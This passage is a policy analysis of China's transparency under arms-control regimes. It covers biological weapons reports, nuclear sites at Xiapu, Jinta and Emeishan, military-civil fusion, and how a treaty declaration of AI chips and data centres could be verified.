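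### China's reports since 1989

The support unit's records up to 2021 allow a comparison with other large countries.

| Country | First report | Years missed, 1987 to 2021 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1987 | None | 35 |
| United Kingdom | 1987 | None | 35 |
| Russia | 1987 | None | 35 |
| China | 1989 | 1987 and 1988 | 33 |
| France | 1989 | 1987, 1988, 1990 and 2003 | 31 |
| Japan | 1988 | 1987, 1989, 1990, 1994 and 1996 | 30 |
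| India | 1997 | All but two years before 2009 | 15 |

Only 11 of the 183 members at the time had filed more reports than China, which began reporting when just 19 countries took part. Participation first reached half the membership in 2021, with 92 reports, and rose to 106 in 2023 and 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025).

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) says China has reported every year since 1989. Another ministry document dates the first report to 1988, most likely because somebody counted the year the report covered instead of the year China sent it.

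It is harder to tell whether China reports on time. Reports on the previous year are due on 15 April, but the BWC Implementation Support Unit's table records only the year in which each arrived. The government says in its white paper of November 2025, as published by China Daily, that it submits its reports on time. If so, it does better than many governments. Of the 102 reports the unit had received by mid-August 2025, 67 had met the deadline. There is no penalty for lateness, and the unit's *How to submit* tells governments that a late report is much better than none.

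China does not appear to publish its reports, although all other members can read them on a password-protected website. In 2025, 65% of all reports were restricted in this way, and *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* (2024) counted only 31 public reports out of 104 for 2023. The United States and Britain publish theirs, so a journalist can look up American biodefence laboratories but has to rely on other governments for a list of China's.

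Many of those governments probably couldn't read China's reports easily either. About 1% of the 437 reports filed from 2017 to 2021 were in Chinese. China filed five in that period, 1.1% of the total, so it almost certainly wrote all of them in Chinese. It was entitled to, since Chinese is an official UN language, but the UN had no budget for translating reports. The support unit didn't add an optional translation tool to its website until 2024.

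China has kept sending these voluntary reports even though it stopped its voluntary reports on its civil plutonium stock. The biological reports probably cause it less trouble, because they don't reveal a growing total that neighbours can quote and most of the public never sees them. Other members would also quickly notice a missing report, because the support unit sends reminders and keeps a table of who has reported.

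### What Washington says is missing

*BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, mentions doubts about whether the reports in general are complete and accurate. The State Department has made specific charges about China.

The oldest dispute is about Form F. The department believes that China began an offensive biological programme in the 1950s and continued it after joining the Convention in 1984. In recent years the department has added that it can't tell whether China ever dismantled the programme. China says it never had such a programme.

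A programme would have broken the Convention only if it continued after China joined. But states are supposed to report any offensive programme since 1946 on Form F, even if it ended before they joined. If the State Department is right about the 1950s alone, China's reports have been incomplete for more than 30 years.

The Chinese ministry's description of its own reports fits this charge. It lists outbreaks, high-security laboratories, legislation, biodefence programmes, publications and vaccine plants, followed by "etc." Those six items correspond to every current form except Form F, which covers past programmes. This is only a hint, because the "etc." may cover Form F, and a state that believes it has nothing to report can tick a box.

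Little of the evidence for a past Chinese programme is public. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who moved to the United States, wrote in his 1999 memoir *Biohazard* that Soviet intelligence had linked two outbreaks of haemorrhagic fever in north-western China in the late 1980s to an accident at a weapons laboratory. He was well placed to know what Soviet analysts thought, but he was repeating their inference about another country, and nobody has published samples or documents to confirm it. American intelligence may have better evidence, though it was also confident about the *Yinhe*'s cargo and turned out to be wrong.

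The newer charges concern Form A. According to The Washington Times, the State Department said in its 2025 report that China had failed to identify two military laboratories, one in Beijing and one in Lingbao, Henan Province. The department also said that China had left out research on marine toxins at Chinese institutions, which is among the work that contributes to American suspicions about China's chemical weapons compliance.

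The charge about the laboratories is the more useful of the two, because other governments can partly check it by looking for the two laboratories in China's reports. China could let everyone else check by publishing a single year's report. If the laboratories were listed, Washington would look careless or dishonest. If they weren't, China would have to explain what they do, since a military hospital laboratory that only diagnoses soldiers' infections may not have to be declared.

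The toxin charge depends more on interpretation. Doctors already use a painkiller based on cone snail venom, and a Chinese institute could be looking for another. Such a project would not be biodefence, so China could reasonably omit it, even if the scientists also learned which toxins were most lethal. If the military paid for the work in order to protect troops against toxins, China should probably have reported it.

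The department says that Chinese research raises concerns about compliance, but it has not accused China of having biological weapons now. It has concluded that Russia and North Korea do have offensive programmes. American officials evidently think their evidence against China is weaker, or that it points to something less serious.

### China's accusations against the United States

China has answered these charges mainly with denials and charges of its own. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman repeated Russian claims about American-backed biological laboratories there and said the United States controlled 336 laboratories in 30 countries. The US government says it helps other countries secure dangerous germs and detect outbreaks, and that the host governments run the laboratories.

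Russia took its complaint to the Security Council that autumn and asked for an investigation. On 2 November 2022 China and Russia voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. This was one of the few times China has had to vote on a real biological investigation, and the target was an American programme.

The accusation raises a fair question about how much members should report on military medical work in other countries. Form A covers a state's own biodefence programme, but members disagree about work abroad. Russia has proposed a new part of the form for it. The wording would closely fit the American projects and would require little of China, unless China has similar projects abroad. But a state could hide military research by moving it overseas, so the gap is worth closing whoever proposes it.

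None of this helps settle whether China left out the laboratories in Beijing and Lingbao, but the dispute does show one disadvantage of openness, which is that rival governments can quote what a country publishes. Chinese officials said that their figures on foreign laboratories came from the United States itself. American officials have much less Chinese material to quote, and a Chinese official deciding whether to publish more would have noticed the difference.

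### From the failed protocol to the working group

In 1994 members tried to fix the lack of inspections by setting up a group to negotiate a protocol, an additional treaty that would have required declarations of relevant facilities and allowed visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected a nearly complete text. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence and commercial secrets. Later that year they tried to end the group's mandate. Guthrie notes in a later report for CBW Events that the group could have continued if it had not needed consensus.

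China says it took an active part in the talks and regrets their failure. It has called for new ones ever since. In September 2021 its ambassador in Geneva urged members to restart the negotiations at their next review conference, and the non-aligned countries asked the United States to change its position, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2021). A month later the Chinese and Russian foreign ministers issued their first joint statement on strengthening the Convention.

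The United States had shifted its position slightly by then. At a members' meeting in 2021, Bonnie Jenkins proposed a working group on strengthening the Convention (CBW Events). The 2022 review conference created one, and its seven topics include compliance and verification (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). The mandate allows for "possible legally-binding measures", which does not commit any state to a protocol.

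China then submitted a working paper in favour of a verification mechanism. Another Chinese ambassador, Shen Jian, repeated the case at the United Nations in October 2025. He called such a mechanism the most effective means of ensuring compliance and said the group should prepare the way for multilateral negotiations to resume (Shen 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*). He welcomed concrete proposals from all sides but did not propose how many visits a country should accept, how much notice it should get, or whether the visits should include military laboratories.

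The group was supposed to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but did not. That December the members' annual meeting could not agree even on its programme of work or rules of procedure and closed on the first of its three scheduled days, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

Delegates made more progress in 2026. By the end of the August session, they had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the text of their final report, up from roughly 60% at the start of February, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Any delegation can abandon these provisional agreements if the whole text fails. The last session runs from 7 to 11 December.

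Even full agreement would not lead to inspections. Members broadly accept that the 2027 review conference should set up another group, open to all of them, to discuss compliance and verification. They have argued mainly about its scope. In February the United States wanted to limit it to Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy them. Many others wanted it to cover more of the Convention, and some wanted to include Article X, on sharing biotechnology for peaceful purposes.

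In August the Dutch facilitator offered a compromise based on the prohibitions in Article I, which cover activities, agents and toxins, and equipment and means of delivery (United Nations). Delegates accepted almost all of it. But the United States had raised questions about the words "legally-binding" at the same session, and some countries insist that verification can't work unless it is legally binding.

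In recent sessions Iran and Russia raised the main objections to the overall package, and Guthrie does not count China among the main objectors. At least one of China's concerns in August was about the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that China had promoted, and not about inspections. The United States wanted to delete a reference to the guidelines, and the Chinese delegation said it could not accept wording weaker than "acknowledged".

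Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding". Even with an agreement, the new group would have to negotiate a mechanism and governments would have to ratify it, so foreign inspectors are unlikely to visit Chinese biological laboratories under this Convention before the 2030s.

### Whether China would accept inspectors

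China has supported a protocol for more than two decades, but throughout that time it has had good reason to expect the United States to block one. A government that welcomed inspections would take this position, but China might take it even if it dreaded them, because doing so carries no risk and puts the blame on Washington.

China's calls for a protocol are weak evidence that it would accept serious inspections, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that China would and would not accept them. A willing China would call for a protocol with a probability of, say, 90%. An unwilling China that counted on an American veto might do so with a probability of 80%. After hearing China call for a protocol, the observer should raise the chance that it is willing from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%. The inputs are guesses, but the result stays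 close to 50% as long as an unwilling government would be nearly as likely as a willing one to call for a protocol.

China has other reasons to want a new treaty. In 2016 it and Pakistan proposed an arrangement that combined export controls with international cooperation, and Shen asked for higher priority for peaceful uses. A protocol could make it harder for Western countries to refuse exports of biotechnology, and China might accept some inspections in exchange.

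The best evidence that China means what it says is its record under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where it has let inspectors into a military laboratory as well as chemical companies. But China was still building up its chemical industry when the convention took effect in 1997, and biological inspections would now open up a biotechnology industry in which it competes with the United States for the lead. Biological inspectors would also have to work out what a scientist was trying to achieve, whereas chemical inspectors mostly compare quantities.

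China could give a more convincing sign on its own by publishing its yearly reports, in English as well as Chinese, or by inviting foreign experts to a biodefence laboratory. Some members already favour such voluntary steps as a way to test ideas for verification, while others see them as a distraction from a binding treaty. Voluntary visits might reduce the pressure for a protocol, so the objection makes sense as a negotiating tactic, but it also gives governments an excuse to show nothing in the meantime.

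The closest China has come to a foreign investigation of its biological laboratories was the search for the origin of COVID-19. A team of international experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) spent four weeks in Wuhan in early 2021, the first two in quarantine. They visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology for a few hours and received summaries of data on early patients, but the WHO's head said afterwards that the team had struggled to get the raw data. That July China rejected plans for a second phase that would have included audits of laboratories, and in June 2025 a WHO advisory group was still asking for genetic sequences and information on laboratory safety. China cooperated poorly, but this is weaker evidence about arms control than it seems. The WHO had no right to enter a laboratory, so it had to negotiate each visit with China, and the team had no declaration to check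 the laboratories against. Chinese officials also faced blame for millions of deaths, which gave them a much stronger motive for secrecy than a routine inspection would. The episode is better evidence of how China treats outsiders who have no legal right of access and might find something damaging. Inspectors on a challenge inspection would have that right, but they too might find something damaging.

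## Where each regime divides civilian from military activity

The newer American charges about China's biological reports centre on military laboratories. They fit a common view that China, across its whole record, declares civilian activity and hides military activity. Testing this view requires telling the two apart, which the arms control regimes do in different ways.

### Owner, purpose or facility

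A treaty can divide civilian from military activity by owner, so that whatever the army runs is military and whatever a company runs is civilian. It can also divide them by purpose, so that a vaccine an army laboratory makes for soldiers counts as peaceful but a nerve agent a private company makes for artillery shells does not. Or it can have a government list facilities and let inspectors visit only those on the list.

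A plant can be civilian in both ownership and purpose and still be closed to inspectors. If a state company enriches uranium for power stations but the government leaves its plant off the list of facilities open to inspection, inspectors have no more access to it than to a warhead factory.

| Duty | Where the boundary lies | Who draws it | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical declarations | By purpose for weapons; for industry, by chemical and quantity | The treaty | OPCW inspectors |
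| Safeguards in China | By facility | China, which writes the list | IAEA inspectors, at the facilities they select |
| Civil plutonium figures | By purpose | Each government | Nobody |
| Reports on nuclear forces | None, since the subject is military | Each government decides what to include | Nobody |
| Biological reports | By containment level for some laboratories, by purpose for biodefence | Agreed forms, which each government interprets | Nobody |

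Ownership doesn't decide whether any of these duties applies, although people often mean ownership when they call a site military. Who draws the line between civilian and military activity probably matters more than where the line falls. The duty on a chemical plant depends on the chemical and the amount, so China can't exempt a plant by handing it to the army. But it can keep a reactor away from the IAEA by leaving it off the list of facilities it offers for inspection, and it can decide for itself when plutonium counts as civil.

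### Does China hide only military activity?

Contrary to the common view, China has declared military sites and withheld information about civilian activity. The declared sites include the army's Schedule 1 laboratory and China's former chemical weapons factories, and China has let inspectors into them. On the civilian side, it stopped reporting its civil plutonium and publishes no official figures for its capacity to enrich uranium, so *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion* (Zhang 2026) estimates that capacity plant by plant from satellite images and Chinese publications. By contrast, the European enrichment companies Urenco and Orano announce their expansion plans in some detail, according to IPFM.

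Someone who holds the common view could reply that the plutonium and the enrichment plants are military, and some of them may be. But if a plant is called military because it is secret, the claim that China hides its military plants is true by definition and therefore uninformative.

The evidence does fit a narrower pattern. China has declared military as well as civilian sites where declarations are binding and inspectors check them, but where disclosure is voluntary it has withheld the quantities that would let others work out how many nuclear weapons it has or could build. The American charges about biological laboratories, if right, would add a case of withholding outside the nuclear field.

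The record doesn't show whether China opened its chemical sites because the law required it or because it no longer had chemical weapons worth hiding. No binding obligation with inspections has yet applied to a weapon that China is known to have wanted to keep.

Other nuclear powers show parts of the same pattern. Britain, France and the United States have become less open about their warheads, and much of the world's civil plutonium is not open to international inspection. By IPFM's count, governments hold about 430 tonnes of separated plutonium that is not available for weapons, and only about 165 tonnes of it is under international safeguards or monitoring.

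Other nuclear-armed states also move the boundary between civilian and military activity when it suits them. France has said that it will use material from warheads it retired in the 1990s to make new ones if necessary. In October 2025 Russia formally left an agreement under which it had pledged to keep 25 tonnes of weapons plutonium out of military use. In June 2026 the British government asked Urenco, which mainly serves power companies, to help it make fuel for military reactors again. Unlike China, none of these countries has entirely stopped publishing figures for its civil plutonium stock.

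### The reactors at Xiapu

Two CFR-600 fast reactors at Xiapu, on the coast of Fujian province, are the hardest case. Each can generate about 600 megawatts of electricity. A reactor of this type has a core of enriched uranium or plutonium surrounded by a blanket of uranium that is almost entirely uranium-238, which can't sustain a chain reaction. Neutrons escaping from the core turn some of the blanket into plutonium-239, the isotope that weapons designers want. If the operator removes the blanket early, unwanted plutonium isotopes have little time to build up, so the plutonium is much better for weapons than what an ordinary power reactor makes.

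The reactors are civilian by ownership and declared purpose. World Nuclear Association's *Xiapu 1* lists the owner of the first as a subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), which also operates it. World Nuclear News' *China starts building second CFR-600 fast reactor* (2020) describes the project as part of a plan for a closed fuel cycle, in which reactors burn plutonium recovered from used fuel. China has maintained that it will use the blanket plutonium only for peaceful purposes, according to IPFM's *Russian laws prohibit military use of HEU supplied to China* (2024).

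But China has also called the CFR-600 a "national defense investment project" and placed it under the rules for military nuclear facilities. The Pentagon reported this in 2023, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons* treats it as a direct contradiction of the civilian claim. That reading may be too strong, since the label could reflect who pays for the project or who guards it. The label still gives officials a ready reason to keep foreigners out. No fast reactor appears on the list of facilities China has offered for IAEA inspection, and there is no public sign that inspectors have visited the CFR-600 site at Xiapu.

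Outsiders have had to infer whether the reactors are running. Chinese sources told Zhang that the first joined the grid in early 2024 and later passed a one-week test at full power. The second probably began trial operation in autumn 2026, though China has not announced it. Thermal images from October are consistent with that start, but the reactors share one cooling-water outlet, so warm water there doesn't show which of them is running.

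### How many warheads the blankets could supply

China has not published how much plutonium the blankets will produce. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates 130 to 165 kg a year for each reactor. The higher figure is half the 330 kg a year that designers expected from Superphénix, a French fast reactor with twice the power. The lower figure is scaled up from Monju, a smaller Japanese reactor. Both assume that the reactors run as planned at full power. France and Japan abandoned their large fast reactors, though Russia has operated two successfully.

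The next step is to divide the plutonium by the amount in a Chinese warhead, which nobody outside China knows. The Institute uses a range from 2 kg, close to some small British warheads of the 1950s, to 6 kg, the amount in the first American test device. The table also includes 3.5 kg, which other analysts use.

| Plutonium per warhead | Warheads from one reactor in ten years | Warheads from both reactors in ten years |
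|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 650 to 825 | 1,300 to 1,650 |
| 3.5 kg | 371 to 471 | 743 to 943 |
| 6 kg | 217 to 275 | 433 to 550 |

The guess about the warhead changes the estimate about threefold, far more than the guess about the reactor, which changes it by about a quarter. The totals could also be higher, because blanket plutonium may be purer than a weapon needs. China could then mix it with less pure material and get up to 75% more plutonium that is still pure enough for a weapon.

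Other estimates are larger or harder to compare. Former American officials writing for New Paradigms Forum expected 1,440 kg of plutonium from the two reactors, which would take both of them about five years at the Institute's rates. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation put the potential at about 100 warheads a year in the 2020s and 200 a year from the 2030s, but it counted plutonium from all of China's civilian plants and set political risks aside. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider 2026) repeats an older estimate that China could produce 1,270 warheads by 2030, and more than twice as many with other designs. These estimates describe what China could do if it chose to, and are not evidence that it has done so.

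Xiapu almost certainly contributed nothing to China's recent growth to about 600 warheads. Its first reactor reached the grid only in early 2024, and the reactor's blanket would then have had to cool and go through a reprocessing plant. The Pentagon's December 2025 report describes a future capability, saying that the reactors "will reestablish China's ability to produce weapons-grade plutonium", according to Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*. Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, dismissed a draft of the report as an old story and called such reports a pretext for upgrading American nuclear forces, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on December 23, 2025* (2025). He was answering a question about missile silos and arms control, so his answer doesn't show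 what China plans for the reactors.

Whether China needs the plutonium depends on how many warheads it wants. The Institute's preferred estimate of the existing military stock is 3.35 tonnes, of which perhaps 20 to 30% is in reserve or in processing. The rest would provide 2.3 to 2.7 kg each for 1,000 warheads, which may be enough, but less than 1.8 kg each for 1,500, which probably isn't. But Korda points out that the Pentagon's annual report has not repeated its forecast of 1,500 warheads since 2022.

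Some analysts doubt that the reactors are meant for weapons. *Is Russia Helping China Expand Its Nuclear Weapons Program*, a Union of Concerned Scientists blog post by Rust and a colleague, argues that fast reactors are complex and that China has more efficient ways to make weapons material. China's nuclear industry has planned such reactors since the 1960s. It began working with Russia on them in 1992 and negotiated the supply of Russian fuel in 1999, long before satellites showed the new missile silos.

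This history is good evidence of why China started the programme, but weaker evidence of what it will do with the blankets. The point about efficiency would matter more if China were still choosing which reactor to build. It has already built these two, and they produce the blanket plutonium as a by-product of making electricity, at little extra cost. China would not be the first country to consider using a civilian fast reactor for weapons, since France did so in the 1980s.

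### Russia's conditions

Russia's terms of sale are the main legal barrier to military use. Its export rules allow highly enriched uranium to go to a nuclear-weapon state only if the buyer guarantees in writing that neither the uranium nor anything made from it will be used for military purposes. A 2018 agreement on the CFR-600 repeats the ban on military use and extends it to materials and equipment that China produces with Russian technology.

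Analysts disagree about whether the ban covers both reactors. The Institute notes that the 2018 agreement refers to a single "demonstration" reactor. IPFM's *Russia to supply MOX fuel for China's CFR-600 reactor* (2024) argues that the clause on technology also covers the second. If the second reactor also runs on Russian fuel, as Zhang's industry source says, IPFM has the better case for now, because the export rules apply to the fuel whichever reactor it goes into. That case would weaken if China switched to its own fuel. CNNC finished a production line for enriched uranium fuel in 2022, and its plutonium fuel factory at Jinta was complete by late 2024.

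Enforcement of the Russian agreements is a bigger problem than their wording. China's 2015 nuclear agreement with the United States requires yearly exchanges of information on by-products and allows China to store separated plutonium from American supplies only at agreed sites. The Russian agreements have no such checks. The Institute doubts that Russia would notice a diversion, or that it would risk a quarrel over one when it depends so much on Chinese trade during its war in Ukraine. Russia could have asked China to put the reactors under IAEA safeguards, as it probably did for its centrifuges at Hanzhong, but there is no sign that it did.

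### One plant, two kinds of plutonium

China would have to separate the blanket plutonium before using it, and its reprocessing plants in Gansu could do this. CNNC built the plants for used fuel from ordinary power reactors, but blanket fuel is easier to process because it is less radioactive. According to the Institute, the main part of one reactor's blanket holds more than 30 tonnes of uranium fuel, and an operator would typically replace it every year.

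Suppose that one of the 200-tonne plants at Jinta spends eight weeks processing 30 tonnes of blanket fuel and separates about 150 kg of weapon-grade plutonium for the army. In the other 44 weeks it processes 170 tonnes of ordinary fuel and separates 1.7 tonnes of civil plutonium. Satellite images would show the same steam all year. If China resumed its yearly reports and declared the 1.7 tonnes, the figure would be correct. The plant would seem to have run 15% below capacity, as it might if it had closed for a few weeks of repairs.

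A declaration limited to civilian activity is therefore weak at a site that does both civilian and military work. It can be completely accurate while the same workers use the same equipment for weapons in the weeks it doesn't cover. Inspectors could probably detect this if they followed all the fuel into and out of the plant, but not if they had access only to the civilian store at the end of the production line, or only during the civilian weeks.

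### The uranium plant at Emeishan

Uranium may be a more immediate route to warheads than the plutonium at Xiapu. Modern warheads generally have two stages, with plutonium in the first and often highly enriched uranium in the second. Zhang estimates that China's old stocks contain enough plutonium for about 830 warheads but enough highly enriched uranium for only 700. To reach 1,000 warheads, China would need about 6 more tonnes of highly enriched uranium.

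Zhang thinks the most likely source of weapon-grade uranium is CNNC's plant at Emeishan, in Sichuan, which he says is entirely outside civilian oversight. He expects the plant to have a capacity of 5.4 million separative work units a year by the end of 2026. Producing six tonnes of weapon-grade uranium takes about 1.2 million units, so in principle the plant could produce that much in under three months. By contrast, Zhang writes that China has offered its plants at both Lanzhou and Hanzhong to the IAEA, not just one plant as its Foreign Ministry's account suggests. Both also appear in the annual reports of China's nuclear regulator.

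Zhang concedes that his evidence is circumstantial. He argues that China already has more enrichment capacity than its power stations need. By his estimate, the other two plants, with imports, could have met civilian demand up to 2025 and left a surplus of about 32 million units. That figure appears to leave out exports of about 17 million, which would cut the surplus by about half. In September 2026 Zhang had calculated that China's total capacity, including Emeishan, would roughly match the needs of the reactors it plans to have by 2030. A government that wanted to stop relying on Russian uranium might build about this much for civilian reasons alone. Those reasons do less to explain why Emeishan is missing from the regulator's reports.

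### Military-civil fusion

China has an official policy of sharing between its civilian and military sectors, called military-civil fusion. President Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 set up a commission to direct it. Under the policy, private companies and universities are meant to supply the armed forces with technology, and state arms makers are meant to sell their own technology on civilian markets. The two sectors are also supposed to share laboratories, standards and infrastructure.

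How far the policy has gone is disputed. American officials have often described it as if it had already abolished the barrier between companies and the army, so that the armed forces can use anything a Chinese firm invents. Sceptics reply that it is largely an ambition. Private firms have trouble getting security clearances and contracts, and the big state arms makers protect their business from newcomers. Some of what the policy encourages is also ordinary, since other governments buy from private companies and pay for university research too.

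The Pentagon's findings on corruption give the sceptics some support. In a report quoted by Korda, it blames corrupt procurement for faults such as malfunctioning lids on missile silos. A state that gets faulty equipment from its own arms suppliers is unlikely to have smooth access to everything its private companies know.

In the nuclear industry, though, civilian and military work shared sites long before the policy. CNNC's first civilian reprocessing plant stands on the site of Plant 404, which once made plutonium for bombs. The United States has mixed the two as well. Its government used the N reactor at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium until 1987 and sold the reactor's steam to generate electricity. Knowing that the policy exists is therefore little help in judging a particular plant. It is more useful to know who runs the site, which regulator oversees it and where its products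 go.

The policy does make a boundary based on ownership less reliable. If the army rents space in a company's laboratory, the laboratory still counts as civilian because the company owns it, so a declaration covering only army sites would miss it. If a declaration covered only civilian sites, the government could take a laboratory off the list by signing a defence contract. Outsiders could not tell whether it had done so for honest reasons of secrecy. The same problem would arise with a data centre that served both a company and the armed forces.

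The chemical weapons regime largely avoids the problem of dividing civilian from military activity. A plant that makes 300 tonnes of phosgene has to declare it and can be inspected, whether the customer is a plastics company or the army. China accepted these terms for its chemical industry in 1997, but it has no comparable duty for its nuclear sites at Xiapu, Jinta or Emeishan.

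## What a declaration of AI compute would ask of China

No treaty requires China or any other state to declare its AI chips or the data centres that house them. China and the United States agreed on several things about AI in 2026, but nothing they have announced requires such declarations.

In September, China and the United States set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The two countries were also meant to use the dialogue to share methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

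After the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic safety measures. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. A list of chips could not show whether either country's military follows that agreement.

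The US and Chinese governments don't use the same name for the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, but Xinhua's report calls it AI throughout. Agreeing on what counts as an AI chip would be harder.

### What a state would report

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a model treaty with some of the most detailed rules yet drafted for declaring compute. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, so the treaty would also ban large training runs. A milder agreement could still borrow its reporting rules.

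Each state would have 120 days to file a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and how they are connected. The state would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, even within the country.

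States would also report training runs, the long computations that create or modify an AI model, before the runs begin. Reporting would be required from 10^22 calculations, and each report would include the code, the training data and an estimate of the total number of calculations. Runs above 10^24 calculations would be illegal. DeepSeek-R1, one of China's best-known models, took about four times that many.

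Inspectors would follow new chips and their memory from manufacture through testing and packaging to installation at a declared site. If they could not monitor a plant, it would have to stop making AI chips.

Other proposals would exempt smaller sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, three of which set a size at which licensing or monitoring of a site begins. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues, and the other two set limits equivalent to about 100 and 1,000 H100s. A higher limit would spare universities and small companies the paperwork, but it would also let a government split a large cluster into several undeclared ones.

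The register in the draft does not mention power supply or owners. Inspectors would want both, for reasons that the table gives.

| Item | Use to an inspector | Who in China has the information | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by type and number | Basis for the other checks | Data-centre operators | Chips that the United States never licensed for sale to China |
| Location and power supply | Allows visits and a comparison with the chip count | Grid companies and officials who review energy use | Targets for spies or an attacker |
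| Owners and main users | Shows who can decide what the chips do | Operators and cloud companies | Military customers |
| Large training runs | Shows what the chips are for | AI companies | Trade secrets and rate of progress |
| Chip production | Stops new chips from going missing | Chip makers | Output and quality of Chinese plants |

### What Beijing already knows

China's government could fill in much of such a declaration from its own records, because it plans computing power much as it plans electricity. In an action plan of October 2023, six government bodies set a nationwide target of more than 300 exaflops by 2025 (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second), with 35% of that capacity for AI.

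A total like this is hard to convert into a number of chips. The AI share of the target is 105 exaflops. An H100 performs about 989 trillion calculations a second with the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, but only about 67 trillion in standard 32-bit arithmetic. The AI share therefore equals about 106,000 H100s if measured in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.6 million if measured in 32-bit. Koopmanschap and Barten, using data from the research group Epoch AI, attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China. An official total could confirm or contradict that estimate only if the government also explained how it calculated the total.

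Energy reviews provide more information about individual sites. Under rules that China's planning agency issued in 2023, a new project needs a review if it will use at least 5 million kWh of electricity a year. That is an average of about 570 kW, enough for roughly 400 AI chips at 1.4 kW each, including cooling. Satellite images can be used to reliably find only data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 7,000 chips at the same rate. Chinese officials should therefore have files on sites about one-seventeenth the size of the smallest that foreigners can reliably find.

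China's industry ministry plans to link the country's public computing centres into a national network by 2028, with standard identifiers for their resources. A centre that wants to sell capacity through the network will have to describe its computing resources. Companies that use all the chips they own have less reason to join, and the army has even less.

These records have gaps. An energy review describes a planned building, so it may not show which chips the owner later installed. A factory with spare power could add servers without triggering a new review. Companies might also hide foreign chips from Beijing if officials were pressing them to buy Chinese ones.

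Closing these gaps would be a large but familiar job for a government that already licenses chemical plants and collects their production figures. Beijing would then have to decide whether to show the results to foreigners. Chinese officials gathered the data to plan investment and power supplies, and domestic rules do not require them to share it abroad.

### Checking one data centre

Suppose China declares a data centre with 100,000 H200s. Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence. Nvidia rates a server with eight H200s at up to 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip. Cooling and other equipment might add 10% in an efficient building, bringing the total to 1.4 kW per chip. At full power, the site should therefore draw about 140 MW (100,000 × 1.4 kW).

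Inspectors can compare this figure with the electricity meter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) calls this power accounting and suggests it as a way to build confidence that a site has no undeclared chips. If the meter showed 168 MW, the site would have enough power for 120,000 chips, and the operator would have to explain the difference.

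A reading of 140 MW is weaker evidence that the declaration is correct, because some chips do much more work than others with the same power. The table compares four possibilities, using manufacturers' ratings for the Nvidia chips and a 2025 estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis for Huawei's.

| What is in the building | Power at full load | Computing power in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H200s, as declared | 140 MW | 100,000 |
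| 120,000 H200s | 168 MW | 120,000 |
| 71,000 B200s, a newer Nvidia chip that China may not buy | 140 MW | About 160,000 |
| 87,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs | 140 MW | About 69,000 |

If the operator had secretly installed B200s, the site would have 60% more computing power than China had declared, and the meter would show nothing unusual. Inspectors therefore have to open some racks to see which chips are inside.

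An operator could also hide extra chips of the declared type by running all its chips below full power. A site with 120,000 H200s would draw 140 MW at five-sixths of full power. Or the operator could overstate the power used for cooling. If it claimed an overhead of 30% when the true figure was 10%, it could account for a reading of 166 MW, enough to run about 18,000 extra chips. Separate meters for the servers and the cooling would show the true overhead.

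The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how to convert power into a number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kW for each H100, so 140 MW would suggest 140,000 chips. An honest operator could face an accusation if inspectors used the wrong conversion.

Serial numbers give a better test. If 5% of the entries for a site were false, a random check of 100 would have a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of finding at least one false entry. But this tests only whether the listed entries are correct, so it would not reveal another 20,000 undeclared chips in a locked room. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes borrowing a method from nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors visit during construction to check that the building has no hidden rooms.

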